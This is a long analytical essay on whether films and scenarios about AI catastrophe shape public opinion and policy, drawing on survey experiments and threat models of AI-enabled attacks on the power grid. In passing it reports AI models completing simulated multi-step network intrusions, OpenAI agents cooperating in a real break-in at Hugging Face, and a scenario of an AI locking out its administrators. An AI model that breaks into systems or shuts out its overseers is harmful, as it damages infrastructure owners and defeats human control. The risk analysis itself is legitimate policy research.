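In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on the AI industry's preparations for a catastrophe. Lawson responded that cybersecurity policy had followed the same script for thirty years. In that script, disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Journalists help by treating the scenario as evidence, reasoning that serious people would not worry about nothing. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* makes a similar complaint about a recent AI documentary, which it says "absorbs the panic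 rather than investigates it".

Lawson also asks who gains from the AI companies' scenarios. Cole and Singer use the phrase "useful fiction" as praise for their own method, but Lawson applies it to a story that a company wants a particular audience to hear. He thinks the audience for these scenarios is Congress, and he compares the exercises to other corporate research that doubles as marketing. He also recalls a 1996 study by the RAND research organisation that imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. When Lawson was writing, the United States was at war with Iran, and cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

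Exaggeration may also help the enemy. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) discusses British press reports that a cabinet minister, Pat McFadden, would warn that Vladimir Putin was ready to cripple the country with cyberattacks. Russia wants Western publics to doubt their infrastructure, and such headlines add to that doubt. Chatham House would rather governments spread basic protections, which some sectors still lack, and focus on everyday threats such as ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

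Defenders of the scenarios can cite Lawson's own concessions. In 2011 he wrote that the tactic seemed to have worked, since cybersecurity had reached the agendas of top officials and the White House had appointed a coordinator for it. He also agreed that governments should prepare for a large cyberattack. Campaigners who complain that nobody in power listens to them might consider that attention a success. It is unclear how much the stories contributed, because there were also real cyberattacks on Estonia and Georgia and an intrusion at Google in those years. But if real events led to the creation of Cyber Command, Lawson can't blame the stories for it either.

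The reassuring evidence from past disasters is also limited by how long the disruption lasted and how far it spread. People coped well with two summer days without power in 2003, when the rest of the continent could send help. That doesn't show how they would cope after ten days with no power anywhere, once hospitals had run out of generator fuel and pumps had stopped delivering water. Lawson's evidence is strong against films that show a violent mob but much weaker against films that show a failing hospital, because people can die even when they treat each other well.

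Thirty years without a cyber-doom is good evidence about what human hackers were able and willing to do in that time. It is weaker evidence about attackers who can hand much of the skilled work to AI. Chatham House itself reports that cyberattacks have briefly disabled power grids in Ukraine, and that hostile states are targeting infrastructure more often and with more complex methods. Lawson can fairly answer that bombing theorists also insisted infrastructure might still collapse in future, however many times it had survived, so they never had to admit a mistake. People who warn of AI attacks can avoid this problem by saying in advance which attacks AI should make possible and by when, but films rarely do this.

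A company that sells protection against a threat has a reason to exaggerate it, but it would also have a reason to warn people if the threat were real, so its interest alone doesn't settle whether the warning is accurate. That interest is still a good reason to ask for evidence beyond the scenario, as Lawson wants readers to do.

### Fear without a remedy

Lawson says that frightening stories often backfire. He can point to history for their effect on governments, and he has also run an experiment on how fear affects individual viewers. Such experiments draw on psychological theory about fear appeals, which are messages that try to change opinion or behaviour by frightening their audience.

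In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people judge a frightening message in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If they think it is trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If they take the threat seriously, they then judge efficacy, which means whether the proposed response would work and whether they could carry it out.

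People who feel threatened and see a workable response tend to deal with the danger. Those who feel threatened but see no workable response deal with their fear instead, and may stop watching, decide the film is nonsense, or resent its makers for trying to manipulate them. The model therefore predicts that a more frightening film can lead to less action if viewers already feel they can do nothing.

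A warning about losing one's photographs can easily meet these conditions. It can describe the loss, explain that a backup would prevent it, give instructions and reassure people that anyone can follow them. Meeting the conditions is much harder for a film about AI shutting down the water supply, because viewers can't repair the control systems, may not know what law to ask for, and may doubt that a letter to their representative would matter. Fear appeals have worked in parts of health promotion but failed in some campaigns on climate change and dangerous driving.

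Efficacy also depends on who is watching. The officials who saw the film of the Aurora generator test could press utilities to fix the flaw. An ordinary viewer of *American Blackout* can do little more than store supplies at home, which helps the household but doesn't affect AI policy.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a related case against campaigns that warn of human extinction through AI. They take extinction seriously and want strong regulation, but object to this way of campaigning. They argue that a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because people push away reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, and that people also struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about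 AI.

They did test which messages people preferred, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

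Trippenbach and colleagues used best-worst choice, also called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most compelling and the least compelling. A respondent therefore saw each message about three times on average, in different company. In the simplest way of scoring the answers, researchers subtract the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by the number of times it appeared:

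score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

If 1,000 people saw a message, and 400 chose it as best and 150 as worst, it would score 0.25. A message chosen equally often as best and worst would score zero. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message from one to five, because they have to choose between messages and can't give everything a four or five, as many otherwise would.

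Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three about children also did very well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. According to the abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

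One message about mental health was a one-sentence story about someone for whom AI was a good therapist until they began to doubt what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for its theme, while the other two messages on mental health averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that vivid but detached storytelling worked less well than a tangible risk. But readers have no time to become absorbed in one sentence, so this is weak evidence about an eight-minute film.

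A best-worst test can't show whether any of the messages would change anyone's mind. Respondents have to choose a worst message in every set of four, so one theme would come last even if all six were highly effective or none had any effect. To find out whether a message about extinction makes people more willing to act, researchers would have to compare people who read it with people who read nothing about AI. Respondents also only judged what would move them, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not count petitions signed or letters sent. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected that worry with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

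None of the six themes was about infrastructure. Like the jobs theme, a power cut is concrete and easy to imagine at home, but an attack by a hostile state might appeal more to the people who responded to weapons of mass destruction. The ranking doesn't show which comparison is better. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilising the public. They explain this apparent exception by noting that its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities. Most people have been through a power cut, so the same reasoning suggests that a blackout film would mobilise the public more easily than a film about extinction.

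Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to measures that also guard against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. They accept that campaigns might instead stop at narrow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. Their plan would suit an infrastructure film fairly well, because a law requiring companies to test whether a model can break into a water utility directly addresses the harm the film shows.

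The best reply to this objection comes from fear-appeal theory itself, which predicts problems when people are frightened and see no effective way to respond, rather than whenever fear is used. A film-maker can therefore add a remedy. The second *Slaughterbots* film came with a specific treaty for viewers to support, and Shepherd has decided that her next project should make prevention attractive. But a line of text at the end may not be enough after half an hour of helplessness. Researchers could cheaply test the effect of a remedy by showing one group a film with a believable one built into the plot, another group the same film without it, and a third an unrelated film.

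### Distraction from present harms

Some critics fear that imagining an AI catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI already does, such as discriminating against job applicants or spreading false information. If they are right, an alarming film could do damage even if it was accurate and proposed a good remedy. Their argument assumes that more worry about one danger leaves less for another.

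*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that assumption in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, one group read headlines warning of an AI catastrophe. A second read about harm AI is already doing, such as treating people unfairly or spreading false information, and a third read about its possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about catastrophe and about present harms.

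Hoes and Gilardi found that the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. This suggests that people do not have a fixed amount of concern to divide among risks. Even after reading the headlines, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about a future disaster.

This is the best direct evidence on the distraction argument, and it counts against the argument. But it comes from headlines, which take seconds to read. Someone absorbed in a two-hour film might respond differently, or might think more about everything to do with AI, including its present harms.

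Time and money are also more limited than worry. A person can say they are very worried about both extinction and biased hiring, but a legislature that spends its session on one bill may have no time for another, and a utility can't spend the same money twice. When Lawson and Chatham House complain of distraction, they mean that governments prepare for a spectacular attack and neglect ransomware or repairs. An experiment on the worries of ordinary people can't show whether that happens. To find out, researchers would have to track budgets and legislative agendas before and after officials became alarmed.

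Infrastructure films also blur the line between present and future harms that the argument depends on. Criminals already attack hospitals with ransomware, so a film in which they use AI to attack fifty hospitals at once shows a larger version of a present harm. Viewers frightened by it might support better backups and faster repairs, which would also help against today's gangs. A film that blamed the same attack on a superintelligence would give viewers much less reason to think of backups.

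## The case that films make little difference

Russell and Scharre both think films shape how people see autonomous weapons. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes a passage from Scharre's book in which he wonders how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Without those visions of killer robots, Scharre asks, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?"

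Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thinks people would probably be uneasy about machines deciding whom to kill even without films about robot uprisings. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), she pointed out that robots in American films and television series vary widely and don't always turn on humanity, and asked why the uprising had become the story people bring up in politics. She suspected that they were already uneasy. If so, people cite these films to express a worry they already have, and both campaigners who hope to create concern with a film and critics who blame films for creating it overestimate the effect of films.

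Public concern about AI could have many sources other than films. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern varied with gender, trust in science, experience of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and whether they preferred caution or unrestricted innovation. These correlations don't rule out a role for films, but they suggest other factors to investigate.

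### Young and Carpenter's experiment

Carpenter and Kevin Young published the main experiment behind this view in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, without showing them any film or video, to test whether the phrase or a reminder of the films behind it changed their answers.

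Carpenter ran a survey through the polling company YouGov in 2013 and explained its wording test on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The 2018 article has the same design and probably analyses the same answers in more depth. The first question asked how people felt about handing targeting decisions to machines. Half the sample read dry military language about "weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots", which makes the machines sound more like soldiers. The second question asked about a campaign for a ban, described to one half as a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons" and to the other half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

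The answers differed only slightly, within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons whatever the wording, and nearly 40% of the sample opposed them strongly. Most also liked the idea of a campaign to ban them.

For the second test, Young and Carpenter gave people a list of Hollywood hits, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards. People who had just ticked *Terminator* would presumably have it in mind when the weapons came up, which psychologists call priming. Young and Carpenter report in their summary for the political science site Good Authority that the reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had already written in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that people who had seen *Terminator* were no more opposed to the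 weapons than people who had not.

Only the most devoted fans, who had seen a lot of science fiction, were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film question first.

| Comparison | What put people in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Robots" or neutral terms | Chance | No significant difference |
| Film question first or last, whole sample | Chance | No significant difference |
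| Heavy or light viewers of science fiction | Their own viewing habits | Heavy viewers more opposed |
| Film question first or last, heaviest viewers only | Chance, within a group defined by its habits | More opposed if the film question came first |

Young and Carpenter also let people explain their answers in their own words, and only a few mentioned science fiction. In the 2013 results, most opponents of the weapons gave moral reasons, such as the importance of human judgment, the need to hold somebody accountable for mistakes, and the danger that a tyrant could use the weapons. Young and Carpenter concluded that the public's fears had more to do with the weapons themselves than with what campaigners called them.

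### Do the films make the fans, or do the fans choose the films?

The result for heavy viewers may not show that watching a lot of science fiction changes people's views. These viewers chose to watch dozens of films, and whatever led them to do so may also have led them to oppose the weapons. Someone who already distrusts machines might enjoy films about dangerous ones. Worried people might also remember more of the robot films they have seen, and so report having seen more.

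A third factor could lead people both to watch science fiction and to oppose killer robots. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter reported that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. If people who keep up with technology also watch more science fiction, fans would be more opposed to the weapons even if the films had not changed anyone's views.

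The stronger reaction to the reminder is better evidence, because the survey randomly chose which fans saw the film question first. It shows that thinking about films can affect what fans say in a survey, but not that films gave them their opinions, since the list may simply have brought existing opinions to mind. The group was also small. If 100 of the 1,000 respondents were heavy viewers, a simple comparison between the two halves of that group would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A difference found in so small a group can easily shrink or disappear when somebody repeats the study.

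Simple comparisons between science fiction fans and other people can be misleading, as a survey about AI in general shows. The University of Delaware reported that in March 2020, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted the country to do more to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it. By contrast, the fans Young and Carpenter studied were more hostile than other people to one military use of AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the Delaware survey using a broader measure of support. Once they allowed for education, income, gender, news habits and several other differences, watching science fiction no longer had a significant link with support for AI.

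To help show whether viewing habits or attitudes came first, Brewer and colleagues also questioned 1,936 adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. Each time, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. People's viewing habits in March did not, on their own, predict how their support had changed by autumn.

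Watching science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched it. Among fans, it predicted 2.65 for those who never talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, but only 1.77 for those who often did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage made the genre's friendly robots seem more believable, while the frightening ones were more interesting to talk about. Together, these combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in attitudes. The study also can't show what any particular film did, because the researchers asked only how often people watched the genre.

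Respondents to the March survey also gave the first thing that came to mind about AI, which roughly measures awareness. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 of the 1,936 named *Terminator* or Skynet. Those who mentioned science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than anyone else. Attacks on infrastructure were not among the common answers.

### How science fiction can hold campaigners back

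Films might still affect politics without changing public opinion. Some scholars of international relations argue that popular fiction has an enabling effect, because it gives campaigners and politicians a shared language for something new. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter looked for such effects by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observing their main events.

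Science fiction also hindered the campaign against autonomous weapons. As Carpenter recounts in Good Authority, scientists began raising the alarm around 2007, but disarmament groups did not launch a campaign until 2013. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of concerned scientists and philosophers, asked these groups for help, they refused because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of stirring up Hollywood fears. The first group to issue a statement included a sentence defending itself against that charge.

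The campaign groups eventually adopted the name "killer robots" partly in self-defence. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared this to a lesson from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". The groups otherwise avoided Hollywood imagery. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and their reports to governments used legal terms. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look like hype.

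This history relies heavily on what campaigners say about themselves, and they have good reason to present their work as sober. The groups may also have turned the scientists down for other reasons, such as a lack of money. But the account fits Russell's experience with the defence official who thought of Skynet. A group that warns about AI attacks on the water supply could have the same trouble with officials who have seen *Leave the World Behind*.

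Carpenter's research complicates the claim that films make little difference. She found that the label had almost no effect on public opinion, but she thought it had helped the campaign get press coverage, which campaigners told her was the label's main purpose. A film could help a campaign in the same way even if it didn't change viewers' opinions.

### How far the evidence reaches

A label takes a second to read and a list of titles perhaps a minute, which leaves no time for the absorption that Green and Brock studied. *Terminator* is also a story about loss of control, so the effect of a reminder of it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a story about human attackers. Experiments with fiction itself have found some effects. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political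 action but did not reduce their trust. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect.

Carpenter herself seems to accept that a frightening scenario can change people's answers. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that public support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. He also doubted that people's own explanations reveal why they object. Carpenter answered in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) that unprompted answers are the best guide to what the public thinks. She wrote that Horowitz would have complained if she had first described weapons that "went haywire" or turned on their masters. His complaint would have been fair, but killer-robot films have those same plots.

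It is still unsettled whether people object to autonomous weapons out of deep moral conviction or make a more flexible judgment that depends on the circumstances. A more recent cross-national experiment, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, also examined this question. If the judgment is flexible, a good film has more chance of changing it.

Young and Carpenter's sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Suppose that about half of the people in each group of 500 oppose the weapons. The margin of error for the difference between the groups, at the usual 95% level, is then

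1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06

or about six percentage points. A phrase that raised opposition by three points could easily have gone unnoticed, yet three per cent of American adults is roughly eight million people. The experiment is good evidence against the idea that the words "killer robots" cause panic, but not against a small and useful shift.

Comparing people who have and have not seen *Terminator* has a different weakness. Almost everyone knows roughly what happens in it from jokes, headlines and other films. If decades of such stories have made the whole country more nervous about robots, people who haven't seen *Terminator* would be more nervous too, and the comparison would miss the effect. Scharre's question about a world without *Terminator* therefore remains unanswered. But for someone deciding whether to pay for another film, it is more useful to know what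 one more would add, which may be very little in a country that already knows the story.

The evidence is also old. In 2013 hardly anyone had talked to a capable AI system, and even in 2020 more than a quarter of Brewer and colleagues' respondents mentioned robots when asked about AI. By 2025 many people had used chatbots, so Palm and colleagues could ask about that experience. It could make films matter less, since people now have a better basis for their views than *Terminator*. It could also make a film about AI more absorbing, because Green and Appel found that stories seem to work better when they fit people's own experience.

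### What this view predicts

Suppose a studio releases a film in March about criminals who use AI to black out a country, and a smaller real attack of the same kind follows in September. If films make little difference, polls should show concern barely changing in March, then rising in September by about as much among people who never saw the film as among those who did. If Russell is right, viewers will already understand the danger better by spring and be readier to support rules against it. The critics also expect the film to change its viewers, but by leaving them frightened, helpless or wrong about where the danger lies.

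Viewers choose what they watch, so a poll comparing them with everyone else would have the same problem as the comparison of heavy and light viewers. A better study would randomly assign people to watch either the film or something unrelated, then question both groups again some weeks later. If films make little difference, the two groups should give nearly the same answers, even in a sample of many thousands. Any difference should be largest among science-fiction fans, many of whom were already worried before the film if Young and Carpenter's respondents are typical.

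## How a filmed attack differs from an analysed threat: the power grid

Judging whether viewers of a blackout film have good reason to worry requires a threat model, an analysis of who could cause a given harm, how, with what resources and against what obstacles, and how likely that harm is. The US power grid is a useful case because film-makers have depicted it blacked out several times, and analysts have tried to work out what a real attacker would need.

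### What an analyst has to work out

| Part of a threat model | What the analyst has to work out | What a film-maker can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Who might do this, and how many such groups there are | Never reveal who did it |
| Motive | What the attackers would gain and what they would risk | Assume that somebody wants chaos |
| Resources | How many skilled people, how much money and how much time they need | Begin on the day of the attack |
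| Obstacles | Everything that has to go right | Show only what goes right |
| Defenders' response | What engineers, police and governments would do | Keep them off screen |
| Recovery time | When the power would return, and where first | End the film before it does |
| Probability | How likely the attack is in a given year | Show it happening |

Leaving out these details can make a better film. *Leave the World Behind* is more frightening because its characters never learn who attacked them. But viewers who know nothing about the attackers can't judge whether anyone like them exists, or what might stop them.

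In 2019, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined the power grid's cybersecurity. Its staff listed who might attack the grid, identified vulnerable parts and reviewed studies of the possible damage.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also put numbers on the answers. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including the disruption of infrastructure. In simplified form, they estimated the risk from each kind by multiplying four quantities:

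expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If 20 gangs each attack water companies twice a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each success does $50 million of damage, the expected harm is 20 × 2 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $20 million a year. If AI then brings in ten more gangs, lets each gang attack four times a year and doubles their chance of success, the expected harm rises to $120 million a year. None of these changes would look dramatic in a film, which usually shows a single successful attempt.

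Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of 2025 raised the expected harm for seven of the nine kinds of attack. AI contributed through all four quantities, and no single quantity mattered most in every case. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the models, and the team experimented with using language models as simulated experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the size of the damage than about the chance of success.

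Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They published the figures so that experts who disagree about a risk can find which number they disagree about, which people arguing over a film can't do because it has no such numbers.

An analyst can also produce an impressive figure without doing most of the modelling. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a cost estimate for a story in which an AI system locks out its administrators, and people then take systems offline because they no longer trust AI. The story was too vague to cost directly, so the estimate scales up two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, as if each had hit the whole United States. Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87% of the territory's annual output. The same share of US annual output would be more than $25 trillion. But a hurricane also destroys homes and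 roads, and the comparison gives no evidence about whether an AI system would lock out its administrators.

### A $100 billion blackout

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a much fuller analysis. It starts with a level of damage, $100 billion, and works out what attackers would have to do to cause it. It estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, which is about ten thousand times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far.

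GovAI considered attackers who physically damage important equipment, and attackers who set off a blackout that spreads through the grid and then keep it going. It found no single technical problem that would stop either group. The main limit was organisation, which a film about one brilliant hacker leaves out. The attackers would have to combine many different skills and use them against dozens to hundreds of targets.

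The most capable states may already be able to carry out this kind of attack on a power grid. GovAI thinks that outside an active conflict, they are held back mainly by fear of retaliation or of starting a wider war, so it is unclear how much more dangerous AI would make them. Less skilled groups may be more willing to attack, but they lack the necessary organisation. An AI system capable of providing it would probably pose even more serious risks elsewhere.

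Many AI companies have promised extra precautions once a model's dangerous abilities reach a certain level. GovAI concluded that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around that one scenario. It thinks a $10 billion attack on the grid would be distinctly easier and might be a more useful basis for companies' thresholds.

GovAI's reasoning seems weakest for attackers in between, such as a middling power already at war with the United States. Such a country has less retaliation left to fear, so its main constraint may be ability, which AI could partly supply. Iran came close to this position in 2026. According to the Washington Free Beacon opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for several days. The plant was fairly minor and the attack did little damage. Grids draw on many plants, so causing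 a national blackout would take far more than closing one.

### Checking the scale

GovAI's comparison is easy to check roughly against a real attack. In December 2015, hackers cut off power in part of western Ukraine, causing the first known blackout from a cyberattack. Power Magazine's *U.S. Cybersecurity Super Team Reveals How Attackers Prompted Ukraine Blackouts* (2016) put the number affected at about 225,000 customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* that the attack affected more than 230,000 residents and that power was off for up to six hours in some areas. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO.

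One person without power for one day is a person-day. Six hours is a quarter of a day, so the two blackouts compare as follows:

Ukraine: 225,000 × 0.25 ≈ 56,000 person-days

GovAI's scenario: 100,000,000 × 7 = 700,000,000 person-days

The imagined attack is about 12,400 times larger, which agrees with GovAI's four orders of magnitude. The Ukrainian figure could be too low or too high, but the difference stays close to four orders of magnitude either way. A power company counts a whole household as one customer, so more than 225,000 people probably lost power, and at 2.5 people per customer the ratio falls to about 5,000. But six hours was the longest outage, and if the average was three hours, the original ratio doubles to about 25,000.

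| Blackout | Cause | Person-days without power | Multiple of Ukraine 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Ukraine, 2015 | Cyberattack | About 56,000 | 1 |
| United States and Canada, 2003 | No attack | Up to 100 million | Up to 1,800 |
| GovAI's scenario | Imagined cyberattack | 700 million | 12,400 |
| *American Blackout* | Fictional cyberattack | About 3.2 billion | 56,000 |

The 2003 blackout also provides a check on GovAI's cost estimate, which works out at about $143 per person-day. That blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, or $40 to $100 per person-day if all 50 million people were without power for two days, and $80 to $200 if the average was one day. GovAI's estimate is therefore reasonable, especially since a long blackout probably costs more per day as food spoils and backup fuel runs out.

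At the same rate, a $10 billion attack would mean about 70 million person-days, close to the scale of the 2003 blackout. That blackout happened without an attacker, so people can take the smaller scenario seriously without imagining a new kind of catastrophe. It would still be more than a thousand times larger than the attack on Ukraine.

Earlier damage estimates look more alarming, partly because they include more kinds of loss. *Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a cyberattack that damages fifty generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. In the middle version, half the power returns after three days and 90% after three weeks. If it returned steadily between those points, the blackout would total roughly 700 million person-days without power, almost exactly as many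 as in GovAI's scenario. Lloyd's put the direct losses at about $130 billion, but the total at $544 billion once it included five years of wider economic effects. Analysts who agree on the size of a blackout can therefore publish damage figures that differ by a factor of four or five.

Lloyd's estimated the cost of a disaster for insurers and published few details of how attackers would cause it. In *Electric grid cyberattack*, Tomes (2024) looked more closely at whether they could. Tomes judged attacks that might cost more than $100 billion highly improbable at the time, but thought AI was improving fast enough that governments and security professionals should give them urgent attention.

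As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its power grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). But a senior energy official warned that the grid's expansion to supply AI data centres was giving attackers more targets.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Each event in a plot can be believable while the whole plot remains unlikely. Suppose an attack needs ten things to go right, each with an 80% chance, and that success at one has no effect on the others. The chance that all ten go right is

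0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Someone who watches the ten scenes in order may find every one of them convincing and leave the cinema thinking the attack is about 80% likely.

Added detail can even make an event seem more probable, an error Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy. In research published in 1983, they asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any flood that fits the earthquake story is also a flood in North America. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. They thought a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely if the question also mentioned a Soviet invasion of Poland.

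The earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to imagine. A blackout film does the same by adding a hostile government, a grudge and an overworked engineer who ignores a warning. Each detail rules out some of the ways a blackout could happen, but viewers may find the film more plausible because of it.

The 11% figure assumes that the ten steps are independent, and they often aren't. Attackers skilled enough for the first few steps are probably skilled enough for the rest, which makes success at all ten more likely. At the extreme, any attacker who succeeds at one step succeeds at all ten, and the overall chance is 80%.

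Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. If attackers can try each step three times, with an 80% chance of success each time, they get past a given step 99.2% of the time and past all ten about 92% of the time. AI could help attackers keep trying because it works cheaply and doesn't get tired, but repeated attempts help only if nobody notices the failures.

Tests of AI hacking suggest how such chains work in practice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish three times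 in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. A small improvement at each step could therefore double the number of complete attacks.

A model with a 96% chance of completing each step, independent of the others, would complete 18 steps on average before failing. The original Mythos Preview completed 22, so the steps in the test were not quite like that. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate.

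Sceptics can also make the mistake of dismissing all attacks on the grid because one film is far-fetched. If thirty independent scenarios each have a 1% chance of coming true, there is a 26% chance that at least one will. A good threat model therefore covers a whole class of attacks that would do similar harm, and lists the obstacles those attacks share.

### AI and the work of coordination

If organisation is the main limit, better AI hackers bring a $100 billion attack closer only if they also make such an attack easier to organise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test of three OpenAI models on a harder simulated network. This time AISI's staff had not planted a way in for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always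 failed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. AISI had spent five months building the simulated network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain a challenge for much longer. AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

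Some of the work GovAI describes takes place inside a single target. Attackers have to plan, combine different skills and recover from failures, and GPT-6.2 Astra did all of that alone. A hundred copies could also run at the same time, for about $17,000 in total at the typical price. A government or gang that once needed a skilled team for every target might now need far fewer people, so AISI's result weakens GovAI's limit.

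Attacking a hundred companies at once is harder than breaking into each of them separately. Preparation would take longer at some companies than at others, so the attackers would have to stay hidden until they were ready at all of them, and then act together. If they had a 95% chance of going unnoticed at each company, independently, the chance of going unnoticed at all hundred would be about 0.6%. Even at 99% per company, it would be only about 37%.

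Attackers wouldn't need to succeed everywhere, though. In the Lloyd's scenario, according to another CFR analysis of the grid, they had to disable only 10% of the generators they targeted. But one company might discover them and warn the rest. CFR thought many power companies might lack the tools to detect an intruder, and that efforts to share warnings quickly across the industry were still at an early stage. Better sharing would make it harder for attackers to coordinate, even if no single company became more secure.

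AISI did not test any of this, because each run involved one network. In July 2026, large numbers of OpenAI's agents cooperated in a real break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, they had a single main target and did not have to cause physical failures in many places at once.

OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model can earn this rating by inventing and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's result supports the rating, but the definition doesn't require a model to coordinate a hundred such attacks, so the rating is not a forecast of national disaster.

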